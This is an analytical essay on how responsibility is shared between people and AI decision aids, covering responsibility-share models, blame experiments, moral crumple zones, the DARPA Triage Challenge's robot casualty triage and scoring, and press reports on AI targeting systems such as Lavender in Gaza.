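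A person can regain some influence when their priorities differ from those of the machine's designers. For example, the designers may have set the software to flag anyone who might be a fighter, while the operator thinks killing a civilian is far worse than letting a fighter escape. The operator then has reason to rely less on the software, even if it is much better at telling fighters from civilians. In one of Douer and Meyer's calculations, the machine was three times as sensitive as the person. The person's share of responsibility was below 10% when they applied similar thresholds, but rose to between 40% and 50% when the thresholds differed more than tenfold.

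Douer and Meyer also found that a person in the loop and a person on the loop can have the same share of responsibility. In both arrangements, the person sees the machine's output and can choose either action. But their calculation leaves out time. If an operator on the loop needs ten seconds to think and gets only five, the operator allows the attack without having decided to.

They conclude that demands to keep a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". That is too strong if "futile" means that the person makes no worthwhile difference. The formula measures how unpredictably a person departs from the software's output, but not what those departures achieve. An analyst who overrules the software once in 100 cases has a share of 0.08, whether that decision prevented an attack on a hospital or on an empty shed.

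*Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) applies the same model to an industrial control room. In one fault scenario, a rational operator would always obey the alarms, given how reliable they were compared with the operator and the consequences of errors. The operator's causal responsibility was therefore zero. The paper warns that organisations may unjustly blame operators who were right to trust the system, and it advises organisations to ask what a person adds besides approval.

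### Why a low share does not excuse anyone

An analyst's share measures independent influence, not moral responsibility, and a higher share is not always better. An analyst who recklessly tosses a coin for every name has a share of 1. Another does his job well, spending an hour on each file and checking the sources, but his share is 0.08 because he agrees with an accurate system 99% of the time.

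A third analyst, who approves every name without reading it, has a share of 0. He is at least as blameworthy as the coin-tosser, but his share is close to the careful analyst's. The careful analyst would have noticed some of the software's errors and the third analyst none, but the formula can reflect this difference only if the software makes errors during the period being measured.

The formula can also understate a person's influence. Suppose that half of the people under observation are fighters, that the software and the analyst are each right 95% of the time, and that the analyst decides without looking at the software's output. The two still agree in about 90% of cases because both are usually right, and the formula gives the analyst a share of only 0.45 even though the software did not influence him. To separate agreement from influence, researchers need to record the person's judgment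 before the machine gives its own, as Holbrook and colleagues did in their drone experiment.

The share is an average over many cases, so it cannot establish who was responsible for one death. Douer and Meyer discuss an alternative measure for a single past event. It gives each person a responsibility of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would have made that person's action decisive. If an attack needed the analyst's approval, that approval was already decisive, so N is 0 and the analyst's responsibility is 1. If any two of three reviewers could authorise the attack and all three did, each reviewer's vote would have been decisive only if one of the others had refused, so N is 1 and each reviewer's responsibility is 1/2.

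They rejected this measure because a designer needs to predict a person's average contribution before anything has happened. It is more useful for an inquiry into the delivery driver's death, which has to judge what a person contributed to a particular event afterwards. Under this measure, the analyst who never reads the files could not defend himself by pointing to his low average. But the measure does not account for what he knew, so he could be fully responsible in this causal sense and still have a fair excuse.

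### Predicted, measured and felt responsibility

The model assumes that people act rationally. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tests how real people compare, using 60 students who played quality inspectors. Each student saw a rectangle on a screen and decided whether it came from a batch of intact items or a batch of defective ones. The defective items were generally longer, but the two batches overlapped in length, so nobody could always be right. A red or green light showed how a classification system had labeled the item.

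Half of the students had an easy version, in which the batches overlapped little, and half had a hard version. Each student worked with two systems. The more accurate one gave a red light for 87% of defective items and 13% of intact ones, and the other for 69% and 31%. Students lost twice as many points for accepting a defective item as for rejecting an intact one. Douer and Meyer calculated each group's measured share from its actual choices. They also asked the students to rate their own contribution from 1 to 7.

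| Task | System | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easy | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easy | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The model's largest error was for students who had the hard task and the accurate system. They should have followed the light almost every time, but they overrated their own eyesight and kept nearly four times the predicted share of responsibility. As a result, they and the system together told the items apart less well than the system did alone. Holbrook's participants had made the opposite mistake when they followed a robot that was only guessing.

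In a second experiment, 30 more students did the hard task with two systems that were equally good at telling the items apart. The first matched the students' priorities. The second was overcautious and gave a red light to 99.6% of the defective items but also to 65% of the intact ones. The model predicted that students would rely much less on the second system, and they did. Their measured share of responsibility was 85% with the second system and 43% with the first, against predictions of 73% and 12%. They relied on the second system too little, though, because they often ignored its green light, which was right 99% of the time.

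Douer and Meyer report correlations of 0.98 between the predicted and measured shares and 0.94 between the measured shares and felt contribution. Each correlation is based on only six averages. A high correlation also shows only that the values rise and fall together, so it can occur even when the prediction is 12% and the result is 46%.

The students' sense of their own contribution depended most on how good they thought the system was, and less on how much they had actually contributed. If soldiers respond the same way, an army that exaggerates its software's accuracy could make operators feel less responsible without changing what they do.

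The questions about felt contribution asked, for example, whether the student had relied more on the system than on his or her own ability, and did not use the word "responsible". A separate question asked whether a human who uses the system "remains responsible" for the classification. Students with the hard task and the accurate system rated their own contribution at 2.5 but their agreement that the human remains responsible at 4.3. The two scales may not be comparable, but the gap suggests that people can think someone contributed little and is still responsible. These students made no choices that could hurt anybody, unlike the Belgian cadets in the simulated drone attacks, who still felt largely responsible when they worked with AI.

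### Whom the public blames

The people who judge an operator after a death are usually outsiders. *In the loop, out of sync*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, reports two online experiments on how laypeople distribute blame. Participants read about a hospital's AI triage system that wrongly classified a patient, who then died. They rated the responsibility of the system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

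In the first experiment, 260 people read one of three versions, in which the nurse had to approve each decision (in the loop), could step in when necessary (on the loop), or had no control once the system was running (out of the loop). Ratings were nearly the same in the first two versions. In the third, they changed by more than 1.39 standard deviations for the nurse and more than 0.73 for the IT staff and the board, but hardly changed for the system.

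These laypeople did not attach great importance to the difference between a human in the loop and a human on the loop, although regulators and researchers do. Their view matches Douer and Meyer's calculation that the two arrangements can give a person the same share of responsibility. A nurse who has time to step in has much the same opportunity to prevent the death under either arrangement. This does not establish whether people would still blame her equally if the system had left her two seconds to react.

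The second experiment, with 520 people, varied the loop and whether the hospital met the conditions of tracking and tracing, which require that a system respond to human reasons and that somebody understand it. When the hospital did not meet them, participants shifted blame towards the IT staff and the board. By the abstract's own figures, the conditions accounted for only about 2% of the relevant variation in ratings for the IT staff and 3% for the board, although it describes the effect as pronounced. The conditions had no significant effect on the nurse's rating.

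So people blamed the designers and managers of a badly controlled system more, but did not blame the nurse less. This could be unfair to her if the bad design kept her from noticing the error. But it need not be a mistake, because one party can deserve more blame without another deserving less. In Douer and Meyer's formula, a larger share for the machine means a smaller one for the person, whereas a board can be blamed more for buying a poor system while the nurse is blamed just as much for ignoring a patient who was obviously dying. To judge how much blame she deserves, an inquiry has to find out what she could see and do.

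### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studied several well-known accidents and their media coverage, named the danger that the nurse faces. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people may wrongly hold someone responsible for an action when that person had limited control over an automated system. The name comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash, absorbing the impact to protect the driver. According to EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, a moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest operator.

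*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) explains why blame falls on the operator. The operator's failure to step in is often the most visible cause of an accident, but decisions taken earlier and elsewhere made that failure likely. The paper lists the frontline clinician, the safety driver in an automated car and the remote operator offshore as people who are often not the most culpable.

The way organisations define a malfunction can have the same effect. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) quotes Elish on aircraft certification. If an autopilot did not fail in any way that its certification recognises, the pilot is the only part of the system left that could have failed. Similarly, if a triage agency's software ranked the injured woman fifth and the ranking met every contractual requirement, the dispatcher who followed it may be the only person anyone can accuse of an error.

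A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows how difficult such cases are to judge. A self-driving Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. According to Devitt (2022), the software had repeatedly changed its classification of Herzberg. It classified her as a bicycle 2.6 seconds before the impact, then as "other" 1.5 seconds before. It sounded an alarm 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for the safety driver to prevent it. The driver had been on her phone, and prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide.

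Uber had made her task harder. The year before, it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, removing the colleague who looked out for hazards and kept the driver company. Staff had also made the safety settings less sensitive because frequent alerts distracted the drivers. Devitt points out that researchers have known since the 1940s that people gradually stop paying attention when they watch a reliable system. They first noticed this in British naval radar operators, who missed more signals the longer they were on watch.

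Devitt also accepts that if the driver had been watching the road, she could have seen Herzberg and taken control. She had more control than the term "moral crumple zone" may suggest, and some blame seems fair, but it is unfair to blame only her. A company that gives one person a task that people predictably do badly, and then removes the help she had, has contributed to the death even if a better driver would have prevented it.

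### "Bad, mad, and cooked" operators

Devitt writes mainly about soldiers who make targeting decisions with AI. She builds on Neta Crawford's observation that armies usually blame excessive harm to civilians on the faults of individuals. "Bad apples" kill civilians on purpose, and "mad apples" have lost the ability to make sound decisions in war. Devitt adds "cooked apples", good soldiers whose army puts them in situations where they cannot properly act on their own judgment. They may then take the blame for what happens, or blame themselves.

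Crawford divides unintended civilian deaths into genuine accidents, deaths that an army's rules, procedures and training systematically produce, and deaths that commanders foresee and accept as militarily necessary. She argues that armies often misclassify the systematic deaths as accidents. If several units use the same faulty software and each investigates only its own analyst, similar deaths may look like unrelated mistakes by individual analysts.

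Devitt holds that a person is morally blameworthy only if they knew the situation, could intervene and were free to decide. Someone with false or partial information is not blameworthy, unless their own actions kept them from being properly informed. An analyst who could have opened the file behind a confidence score but never did would therefore have no excuse.

Devitt's military example of a crumple zone is the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people. According to an account by Donati that she cites, the army punished 12 of the 16 personnel involved, with measures such as removal from command, reprimands and retraining. The 16 included a general officer as well as the aircrew, so not all of them were close to the attack. Médecins Sans Frontières asked who in the chain of command was ultimately responsible and never got an answer.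 Devitt objects that nobody at a higher level answered for the systems and procedures that led to the attack.

Soldiers can also hold themselves responsible for too much. Devitt calls an operator an "extreme moral witness" if he experiences his target's humanity so intensely that harming the target conflicts with his own moral beliefs. This can happen because the law requires operators to watch closely for civilians. She cites a 2019 air force study in which about 6% of remote pilots had post-traumatic stress disorder, and adds that most remote pilots do not suffer such harm. She wants operators to feel responsible for their decisions without ceasing to care or taking on the guilt of a whole organisation.

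Devitt suggests that AI could protect operators by limiting how much disturbing material each person sees, or by spreading it across a team so that together they still witness everything. But the footage that distresses an operator may also show him that children are playing in a courtyard, and software that hides it could cause deaths for which he would later blame himself. Sharing the footage avoids this risk if someone with the authority to stop the attack sees each part in time.

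She also proposes interview questions for operators to answer as they go through a past decision step by step. They would describe when they felt responsible, when they felt free to apply their own considerations and when they felt capable of deciding, and what changed those feelings. The answers would provide information that Douer and Meyer's formula cannot. For example, an analyst might explain that he agreed with the software because refusing meant writing a justification to his commander. Feelings are still poor evidence of guilt, since a blameless operator may feel responsible and a careless one may not.

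### Delegating a moral choice

People who would rather not feel responsible can sometimes let a machine choose for them. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) study what people do when the choice is their own. Earlier studies, which mostly asked people to judge hypothetical cases, suggested that most would refuse to let a machine choose. In work that Hüholt and Szech cite, Bigman and Gray found that people disliked machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the decisions turned out well.

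The researchers ran two experiments with a total of 5,639 participants. Participants chose between two real donations. One would give a mosquito net to one child, and the other would give vitamin A supplements to seven children. Both reduce the risk of early death. In the first experiment, the researchers paid out the donation for one participant in ten. Participants could decide for themselves or delegate the choice, some to an AI system and others to another participant. Those who delegated would not learn the outcome.

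| Experiment | Delegated to AI | Delegated to a person |
|---|---|---|
| 800 participants, mainly students | 17% | 6.75% |
| Broader German and American samples | 27.8% | 18.3% |

Most people in every group decided for themselves. In the first experiment, people were no more likely to delegate to the AI when the task was to destroy a donation than when it was to give one.

Half of the participants in the second experiment knew that their choice was hypothetical. Real consequences increased delegation to AI from 25.9% to 29.7%, but reduced delegation to a person from 20.7% to 15.9%. People who delegated reported less responsibility, by about three-quarters of a point on a five-point scale. The reduction was about a quarter of a point greater with AI. Hüholt and Szech conclude that people use AI to shift responsibility away from themselves.

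Participants' reasons do not obviously fit this conclusion. In the first experiment, 44% of those who delegated to AI said it would make a better decision, while 19% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a person, 4% gave the first reason and 44% gave the second. The simplest interpretation is that people chose the AI because they thought it was better at the task.

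Hüholt and Szech reply that people may have talked themselves into that belief. They had told participants almost nothing about the AI, which left room for wishful thinking. Participants who could delegate to it rated its ability at 2.81 out of 5 when the consequences were real and 2.63 when they were not. If the ratings were sincere estimates, real consequences should not have raised them. The ratings of participants who could delegate only to a person did not change. This is good evidence that the stakes influenced beliefs about the AI, but the effect was small. Delegation also may not have caused the lower sense of responsibility, because people who already felt less responsible may have been more inclined to delegate.

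An officer at the plant who must choose between two red patients has the same temptation, and it is stronger if he expects others to hold him to account. Hüholt and Szech cite an experiment by Feier and colleagues in which people were punished less for a bad outcome if they had delegated the task to a machine rather than a human. Software could therefore protect an officer from other people's blame as well as his own guilt. This benefits the casualty only if the software also chooses better than the officer would have.

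Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022), in *Capable but Amoral?*, studied trust and responsibility together in simulated drone missions, some for search and rescue and others for defence. Participants worked with a human or AI expert that either advised them or made decisions they could veto. They considered the human more morally trustworthy but the AI more capable, and they accepted the AI's recommendations and decisions more often. They also held the AI less responsible than the human expert, and assigned part of the responsibility to the system's programmers and sellers instead.

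People may therefore follow software on moral questions if they believe it is better at the task, even if they think a human has better moral judgment. The participants' willingness to include programmers and sellers also suggests that the public might not put all the blame on the operator. But programmers and sellers are rarely present when an ambulance leaves or an analyst approves a name, so an inquiry that begins with the people who were there may never reach them.

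## Field trials of robots that find and assess casualties

In the laboratory experiments, researchers chose the patient card, drone image or short film that each participant saw. Robots at a disaster must first find the casualties, and their sensors may pick up very little. The DARPA Triage Challenge tested robots in staged disasters from 2023 to 2026. From 2025 it also tested how well the robots worked with medics.

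### Three years of staged disasters

DARPA held a competition each autumn and made it harder each time. Teams sent in drones and ground robots, which had to find and assess casualties without touching them. The casualties were actors and manikins with simulated injuries.

The 2025 event staged the crash of a C-130 transport aircraft and a night ambush, according to DARPA's *Systems Competition* page for that year. Fog, smoke, flashing lights and recorded gunfire interfered with the sensors, and organisers hid some casualties under shallow rubble. DART, a team from the research organisation Battelle, won with 728 points, while one team scored nothing on either course. DART scored 536 on one course but only 192 on the other, where three teams beat it, so a robot's result in one staged disaster was a poor guide to its result in the next.

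The final took place in November 2026 at Disaster City, a training centre in Texas. It began with four tests in which the machines, working alone, had to find casualties, pick out urgent cases within five minutes, assess injuries and alertness, and measure heart and breathing rates. The best four teams then worked with medics. TecnoAndroid's *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* describes two settings for these runs: an open-air market after a tornado and a military base after a night attack. The top two teams competed in a last run at an infrastructure site.

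### What the scores rewarded

DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) set out how the final worked. In the search test, a computer counted the casualties found and the false reports every five seconds:

score = 100 × Σ(L − 0.5K) / (C × T)

L is the number of casualties found so far, K the number of false reports so far, C the total number of casualties and T the number of counts. The score could not fall below zero. A team would score 50 if it found every casualty halfway through, or if it found half of them at the start and none afterwards.

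The penalty for a false report was half the reward for a real find, so reporting a doubtful sighting raised the score on average if it had more than a one in three chance of being a casualty. The test of urgent cases used the same penalty for a wrong category, whether the machine had called a bleeding woman non-urgent or a man with a sprained wrist urgent, although only the woman might die of the mistake.

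For the runs with medics, DARPA combined five measures.

| Measure | Weight |
|---|---|
| Dying casualties whom a medic reached in time | 20% |
| How fast and accurately the machines located casualties | 25% |
| How fast and accurately the machines sorted them | 25% |
| Correct evacuation priorities | 15% |
| Correct choices for the first evacuation vehicles | 15% |

Teams earned 15 extra points if their robots steered themselves for at least 60% of the run, the same number they earned for reaching three-quarters of the dying casualties. DARPA describes the grand prize as going to the team that saved the most lives, but under these rules a team could win even if its medics reached fewer dying people than a rival's did. The rules also counted a casualty as treated once a medic arrived in time to help, so the score did not depend on whether the treatment was right.

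### What reached the medics

Each team had to give the medics a map on a phone or tablet that showed at least where each casualty was, whether the case was urgent, and any severe bleeding or difficulty breathing. Teams had at least an hour beforehand to show the medics how to use it.

Tucker (2026) watched RoboScout, the University of Maryland's team, rehearse with two working medics at a staged pile-up of 13 vehicles in Virginia. Two drones and three robot dogs searched for ten minutes while medic James Martin watched pins appear on his tablet, red for high need, yellow for lower need and black for dead. One yellow pin had no photograph yet. A red one came with reports of bleeding, an amputation, closed eyes and no speech or movement. Before they ran onto the course, Martin told his partner, "You go to 22, I'll go to 1".

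The map had set the order of treatment before the medics examined anyone. When they reached a casualty, they could still find injuries the robots had missed. Martin was about to put a tourniquet on a manikin's severed arm when blood burst from her thigh, and he stopped the bleeding with his finger. But a casualty wrongly given a yellow pin would have waited until a medic was free, and the mistake would have been hard to notice from elsewhere on the course.

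The competition left that check entirely to the medics. DARPA required the software to find and sort casualties without human help, and it barred team members from confirming or rejecting a category. This makes sense in a contest between machines, but a rescue agency would probably want an operator to review the categories, since an operator with a live picture could correct an obvious error before a medic ran to the wrong person.

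### RoboScout's victory

RoboScout won the $1.5 million grand prize, which tested machines working with medics, and DART came second, even though DART had won three of the four tests of machines alone. RoboScout had won only the test for vital signs.

TecnoAndroid's account suggests a reason. DART used only drones, which were very fast but assessed each casualty once, while RoboScout's robots went back to people they had already seen. In the last run, RoboScout's medics stopped treatment five minutes before the end to review their priorities, and the team caught three cases of hidden internal bleeding. Reassessment is good practice, and the 2008 triage committee had wanted it. The timing also suited the rules, under which evacuation priorities were judged by each casualty's condition in the last five minutes, but medics at a real disaster do not know when those minutes will be.

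RoboScout and its medics found every casualty in the final, while medics without robots found about half, according to TecnoAndroid, Infobae's *Un equipo universitario ganó USD 1,5 millones con perros robot y drones* (2026) and UA.News' *W USA zespół uniwersytecki wygrał 1,5 mln dolarów w konkursie agencji obronnej*. Infobae and UA.News both cite a report by Ars Technica, and TecnoAndroid's details closely match theirs, so the three articles probably share one source. DARPA's results page lists winners and prizes but not how many casualties each team found. The number of casualties to be found is also uncertain. Infobae gives 54 victims for the tornado scene, while TecnoAndroid gives 54 in one place and 34 per semi-final scenario in another.

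Even if the figure is right, it is unclear how much of the difference came from the robots' skill. The comparison group was two medics working alone, while RoboScout's two medics had a fleet of robots, people to run them and a ten-minute head start on the search. Six extra volunteers with torches might also have found many of the people the two medics missed. A comparison with responders who had the same number of helpers would show what the machines added. Finding people is also only part of saving them, and none of these accounts reports how many dying casualties each group reached in time.

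The challenge's results support the claim that robots can help a very small group of medics find people they would otherwise miss. DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, went further and said that the challenge had "decisively proven" the superiority of teams of humans and machines (Herschbach, 2026), but a few runs in staged scenes are too little evidence for that.

### Who was steering

The same press reports put RoboScout's manual control at almost 40% of each run. The rules allowed people to steer the robots but not to do the triage, so the figure covers driving and flying, not the share of casualties that people judged.

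It may also reflect the rules more than the robots. To earn the bonus, teams needed 60% autonomy, so they had a reason to steer for as long as that allowed, and Infobae notes that RoboScout stayed just under the limit on manual control. DARPA counted time as manual whenever an operator entered a marked zone around the controls, so one person correcting one robot's path could add to the manual total while the other robots ran by themselves.

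Steering can still affect triage. In the runs with medics, operators could see the casualty reports. They could not change a report they doubted, but they could drive a robot dog back for another look. If a wrong report went uncorrected because nobody sent the dog back, investigators would have to ask what the operator had seen, even though the software had officially made the assessment alone.

### A network that fills in missing signs

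RoboScout's software also infers things its sensors did not observe. Derek Paley, who leads the team, told Herschbach that its "inference engine" deduces "both observable and unobservable health states". *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* describes a system that makes similar deductions, built by the Carnegie Mellon University team that came fourth of 11 in 2024. The paper reports results for 20 casualties over two runs. The researchers left out a third run because of a hardware failure.

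The system works in four steps:

1. Robots record the casualty with cameras, radar, laser scanners and microphones.
2. Separate programs, called detectors, each look for one sign, such as severe bleeding or closed eyes. Many return nothing because of smoke, debris or a bad angle.
3. Matching software groups the reports from different robots that concern the same person.
4. A Bayesian network takes the signs that the detectors reported and works out the probable state of the others.

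A Bayesian network is a set of linked variables, each with a table of probabilities that depend on the variables linked to it. The researchers had no suitable data from real incidents, so they asked three experts in emergency medicine how the signs are related and converted the answers into probabilities. If the experts said that one thing almost always causes another, as a leg amputation causes severe bleeding, the researchers used a probability between 0.8 and 0.95. They used 0.4 to 0.6 for looser links, and 0.7 for the chance that a person with a head wound has closed eyes.

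Suppose that a robot sees closed eyes but cannot see the rest of the head. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that one casualty in five has a head wound and that 30% of the others have closed eyes. Then:

chance of a head wound = (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.37

Knowing that the eyes are closed almost doubles the chance of a head wound, from 20% to 37%. But it is still more likely that there is no wound, so a system that reports only the more likely answer would describe the head as normal.

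The network made the robots' reports far more complete. The table compares the detectors alone with the full system.

| Sign | Detectors alone, correct out of reported | With the network, correct out of reported |
|---|---|---|
| Severe bleeding | 6 of 12 | 12 of 19 |
| Respiratory distress | 5 of 6 | 16 of 19 |
| Head injury | None reported | 15 of 19 |
| Torso injury | None reported | 11 of 19 |
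| Leg injury | 8 of 14 | 11 of 19 |
| Arm injury | 3 of 14 | 8 of 19 |
| Eyes open or closed | 0 of 1 | 8 of 19 |
| Movement | None reported | 8 of 19 |
| Speech | 3 of 8 | 7 of 19 |
| All signs | 25 of 55 | 96 of 171 |

The robots found 19 of the 20 casualties. A perfect system would have made 180 correct assessments, one for each of nine signs in all 20 people. The network raised the number of correct assessments from 25 to 96. It also raised the number of wrong assessments from 30 to 75, because the system now gave an answer for every sign of every person it found.

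The researchers found that the network did better than random guessing, but that is an easy standard to beat. If most of the casualties had no head wound, for example, a program that always reported a normal head would have done well on that sign without any reasoning.

In 2024, wrong answers carried no penalty, so filling in a blank could only help a team's score. DARPA introduced penalties in 2025. Under those penalties, the 2024 answers would have earned the detectors 18 points and the full system 84, not counting points for location, speed and vital signs, so the network would still have raised the team's score. But its answers on arm injuries, eyes, movement and speech would have lost 25 points in total, and the team would have scored higher by leaving those four blank.

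The final partly restored the incentive to guess, because a missing answer on alertness, evacuation priority or vital signs lowered the score as much as a wrong one.

### When a medic cannot tell a guess from a measurement

If a report has no entry for a casualty's torso, the medic knows that she has to look, but if it wrongly describes the torso as normal, she may go to somebody else. In the Carnegie Mellon runs, the detectors reported nothing about anyone's torso, so the network inferred all 19 torso entries, and eight were wrong.

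No medic relied on these reports, which went to a scoring computer. If a medic had, she would have received an average of about four wrong signs out of nine for each casualty. Accuracy varied by sign. For severe bleeding and respiratory distress together, correct reports rose from 11 to 28, while wrong ones rose only from 7 to 10. Both conditions can kill within minutes, so a medic choosing whom to run to first would probably have been better off with the network. She would have had much less reason to trust it about whether a casualty could speak or move.

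Inferred signs can also make weak evidence look strong. If a detector mistakes a leg bent under the body for an amputation, the network may infer severe bleeding from that. The medic then sees two signs that seem to confirm each other, although both come from the same detection error. Holbrook's participants became more confident when a guessing robot agreed with them, and a medic could become surer of a casualty's condition because the software had repeated its own error. The system also does not yet use the detectors' confidence scores, so it gives a doubtful detection as much weight as a clear one.

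If a casualty dies because a medic believed a "normal" that the system had inferred rather than measured, the medic has a fair excuse, because the screen didn't show the difference. The display's designers knew the difference and could have marked it. The researchers want future versions to communicate uncertainty to responders, and they want robots to aid human experts rather than replace them.

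### Measuring pulse and breathing from a distance

RoboScout's dogs measure a pulse from the colour of the skin. They extend an arm with a high-resolution camera and point it at the forehead and cheeks, and software looks for the rate at which the colour varies. If the strongest variation repeats 1.2 times a second, the pulse is 72 beats a minute. A 3D camera measures breathing from the movement of the chest.

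Anything else that changes the image at a similar rate can cause a false reading. A casualty who shivers twice a second, for example, may produce a reading of 120 a minute. The Carnegie Mellon researchers warn that movement of the camera or the body can hide the motion of the chest, and that such methods usually need a steady view of someone who is still. A drone in the wind rarely has a steady view. Blood, dust or an oxygen mask may cover the skin that the camera must record. Darker skin absorbs more light, which can weaken the colour signal.

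DARPA counted a heart rate as correct if it was within five beats a minute of the true value, and a breathing rate if it was within three breaths. Chest straps provided the true values, according to a programme summary by DARPA (2026). These margins are reasonable for following a patient, but they can matter near a cut-off. For example, the rules treated more than 35 breaths a minute as a sign of respiratory distress, so a robot that measured 34 when the true rate was 37 would have missed the sign but still received full marks for its measurement.

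Conditions in the vital signs test were also easier than at a disaster because a robot could ask volunteers to keep still, and those who were able would do so for up to 30 seconds. A confused or panicking casualty may not keep still. RoboScout's prize shows that it measured vital signs better than its rivals, but DARPA's results do not include its error rate. Even an overall error rate would not show whether the robot made most of its errors on people who had dark skin, were moving or were covered in blood. An agency buying such a robot would need a separate error rate for each of these groups, because a robot that is right about most people could still be regularly wrong about some groups.

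### Declaring someone dead

The competition required machines to report deaths. Under the rules, a casualty counted as dead if their chest did not rise and fall and they were unresponsive, meaning they neither moved nor made a sound after the robot spoke to them. In the rehearsal, a black pin marked such a person on RoboScout's map.

The violet category of the Aerial Remote Triage System avoids this. Its designers had an ethical reason for it, but there is also a strong practical one. A robot using DARPA's definition could mistake someone for dead if they had been deafened by an explosion and were lying still under a heavy coat, breathing faintly. The rules placed the dead in the lowest evacuation class, together with people who could walk, so a casualty mistaken for dead could miss both treatment and transport. From a violet pin, medics would know that nobody has yet confirmed a death.

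Even with a separate violet category, someone must still decide how soon to check those casualties. If medics always leave them until last, the violet label will have the same effect as a black one. But the category does leave the declaration of death to a person who can feel for a pulse and later explain the decision to the family.

### What actors and make-up leave untested

DARPA worked hard to make the scenes realistic. TecnoAndroid reports that about 500 volunteers, chosen from almost 8,000 applicants, played the casualties. Make-up artists gave them fake wounds, and the team warmed the artificial blood so that it would cool on the ground like real blood and look realistic on a thermal camera. Each volunteer received cues through an earpiece for when to act as if their condition was getting worse.

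Volunteers cannot fake an abnormal pulse, so DARPA used athletes. Some pedalled exercise bikes to raise their heart rates, while endurance athletes with resting rates of around 40 beats per minute provided the low readings. This tests whether a camera can measure fast and slow heart rates, but not whether it can do so in a person who is bleeding to death. Exercise sends blood to the skin, whereas severe blood loss draws it away and leaves the skin pale and cold. The colour changes that the camera uses to detect a pulse may therefore be weakest in the people who most need help.

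The software had also been trained mainly on simulated injuries. Jeremy Pamplin, who ran the programme for DARPA, said the teams' models still need testing on data from real trauma patients. Joshua Gaus, an engineer on the RoboScout team, told the University of Maryland that robots miss people who are half buried or have lost a limb if the training data contained no such cases.

Paley admitted that nothing worked on RoboScout's first day at the final, and the team retrained its models overnight. The winning software had therefore partly adapted to this site. After an explosion, an agency could not count on having a night to retrain. If it did change the software during a disaster, somebody would have to decide whether a few hours of testing were enough to trust the new version with people's lives.

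Some of the rules made the robots' work easier. Support staff wore yellow vests and stayed in marked areas where possible, so that robots would not report them as casualties. Casualties did not begin to deteriorate until the medics arrived, so nobody could die during the robots' ten-minute search. In the runs with medics, teams could also ask the organisers where to find people who had died since the start. At a real disaster, the robots would have to detect those deaths.

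The rules also never required systems to make the hardest judgment in triage, that a living person is beyond help. Systems had to choose four to twelve people for the first vehicles, but DARPA's categories had no equivalent of SALT's grey category, and an unresponsive casualty who was still alive always had the highest evacuation priority. Success in the final is therefore no evidence that software can make that judgment well.

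The test would also not have covered the injured woman at the chemical plant. Under the rules, courses were not expected to include hazardous materials, uncontrolled fire or extreme temperatures, and organisers could delay runs because of high wind or heavy rain. RoboScout is now adapting its system to chemical and biological exposure. If an agency relies on the system after a chemical leak before anyone has tested it in those conditions, the agency could not later call a sensor failure unforeseeable.

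## The record of AI targeting systems in war

DARPA published its scoring rules, so outsiders can work out what a high score meant. Armies publish almost nothing comparable about the software that helps them choose whom and what to attack. Most of the public record comes from soldiers and officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. Governments and companies have also made official statements, which outsiders can rarely check, and a few outside bodies have investigated.

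Several armies use AI targeting systems. Nadibaidze's *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making* describes Ukrainian programs nicknamed "artillery Uber", which combine radar, drone footage and other data and send Russian positions to artillery units. Reporters have looked more closely at Israel's systems in Gaza and the American system in the 2026 war with Iran.

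### Lavender and the Gospel

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) is based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and used AI to generate targets. They described Lavender as a program that marked suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including low-ranking ones. In the first weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people.

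The program reportedly scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100, based on how many of certain characteristics they had. Fortune (2024) adds that its data included some civil defence workers, so the program could have learned to treat a rescuer's habits as signs of militancy. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings rather than people as targets, and does so "almost automatically", according to earlier reporting cited by The Conversation. A third program, "Where's Daddy?", reportedly alerted the army when a man marked as a target had gone home. The officers said that the army usually attacked such men at night, with their families present, so marking a man by mistake also endangered his family.

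The army did not require officers to find out why Lavender had marked someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One officer told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that it belonged to a man, although the army knew about 10% of the entries were errors.

The Israeli military denies much of this. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives (The Washington Times, 2024) and called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources (Opinio Juris, *Expedient or Reckless?*, 2024). A few days later, its spokesman Nadav Shoshani defended using Lavender to collect and analyse information about alleged targets (UPI, 2024). A magazine article in the AI Incident Database quotes the military's rule that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" of each target. In November 2023, the military had acknowledged using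 automatic tools to produce targets quickly.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | Unnamed sources: several officers |
| Review took about 20 seconds | Unnamed source: one officer, describing his own work |
| About 10% of entries were errors | Unnamed sources, citing a check by the army |
| Lavender is only a database | Official statement |
| Analysts must verify each target independently | Official statement |
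| Four Israeli digital tools use faulty data and inexact approximations | Investigation by Human Rights Watch (2024) |

Some of these claims are compatible, because the military described a rule while the officers described what happened in practice, and people under pressure often break rules. An intelligence officer quoted in a Ynetnews article that relayed earlier reporting said superiors were always demanding more targets. A database can also become a target list if people treat it as one. Nadibaidze thinks this happened: the army may have meant Lavender and the Gospel to store information for analysts, who then apparently used them to validate targets.

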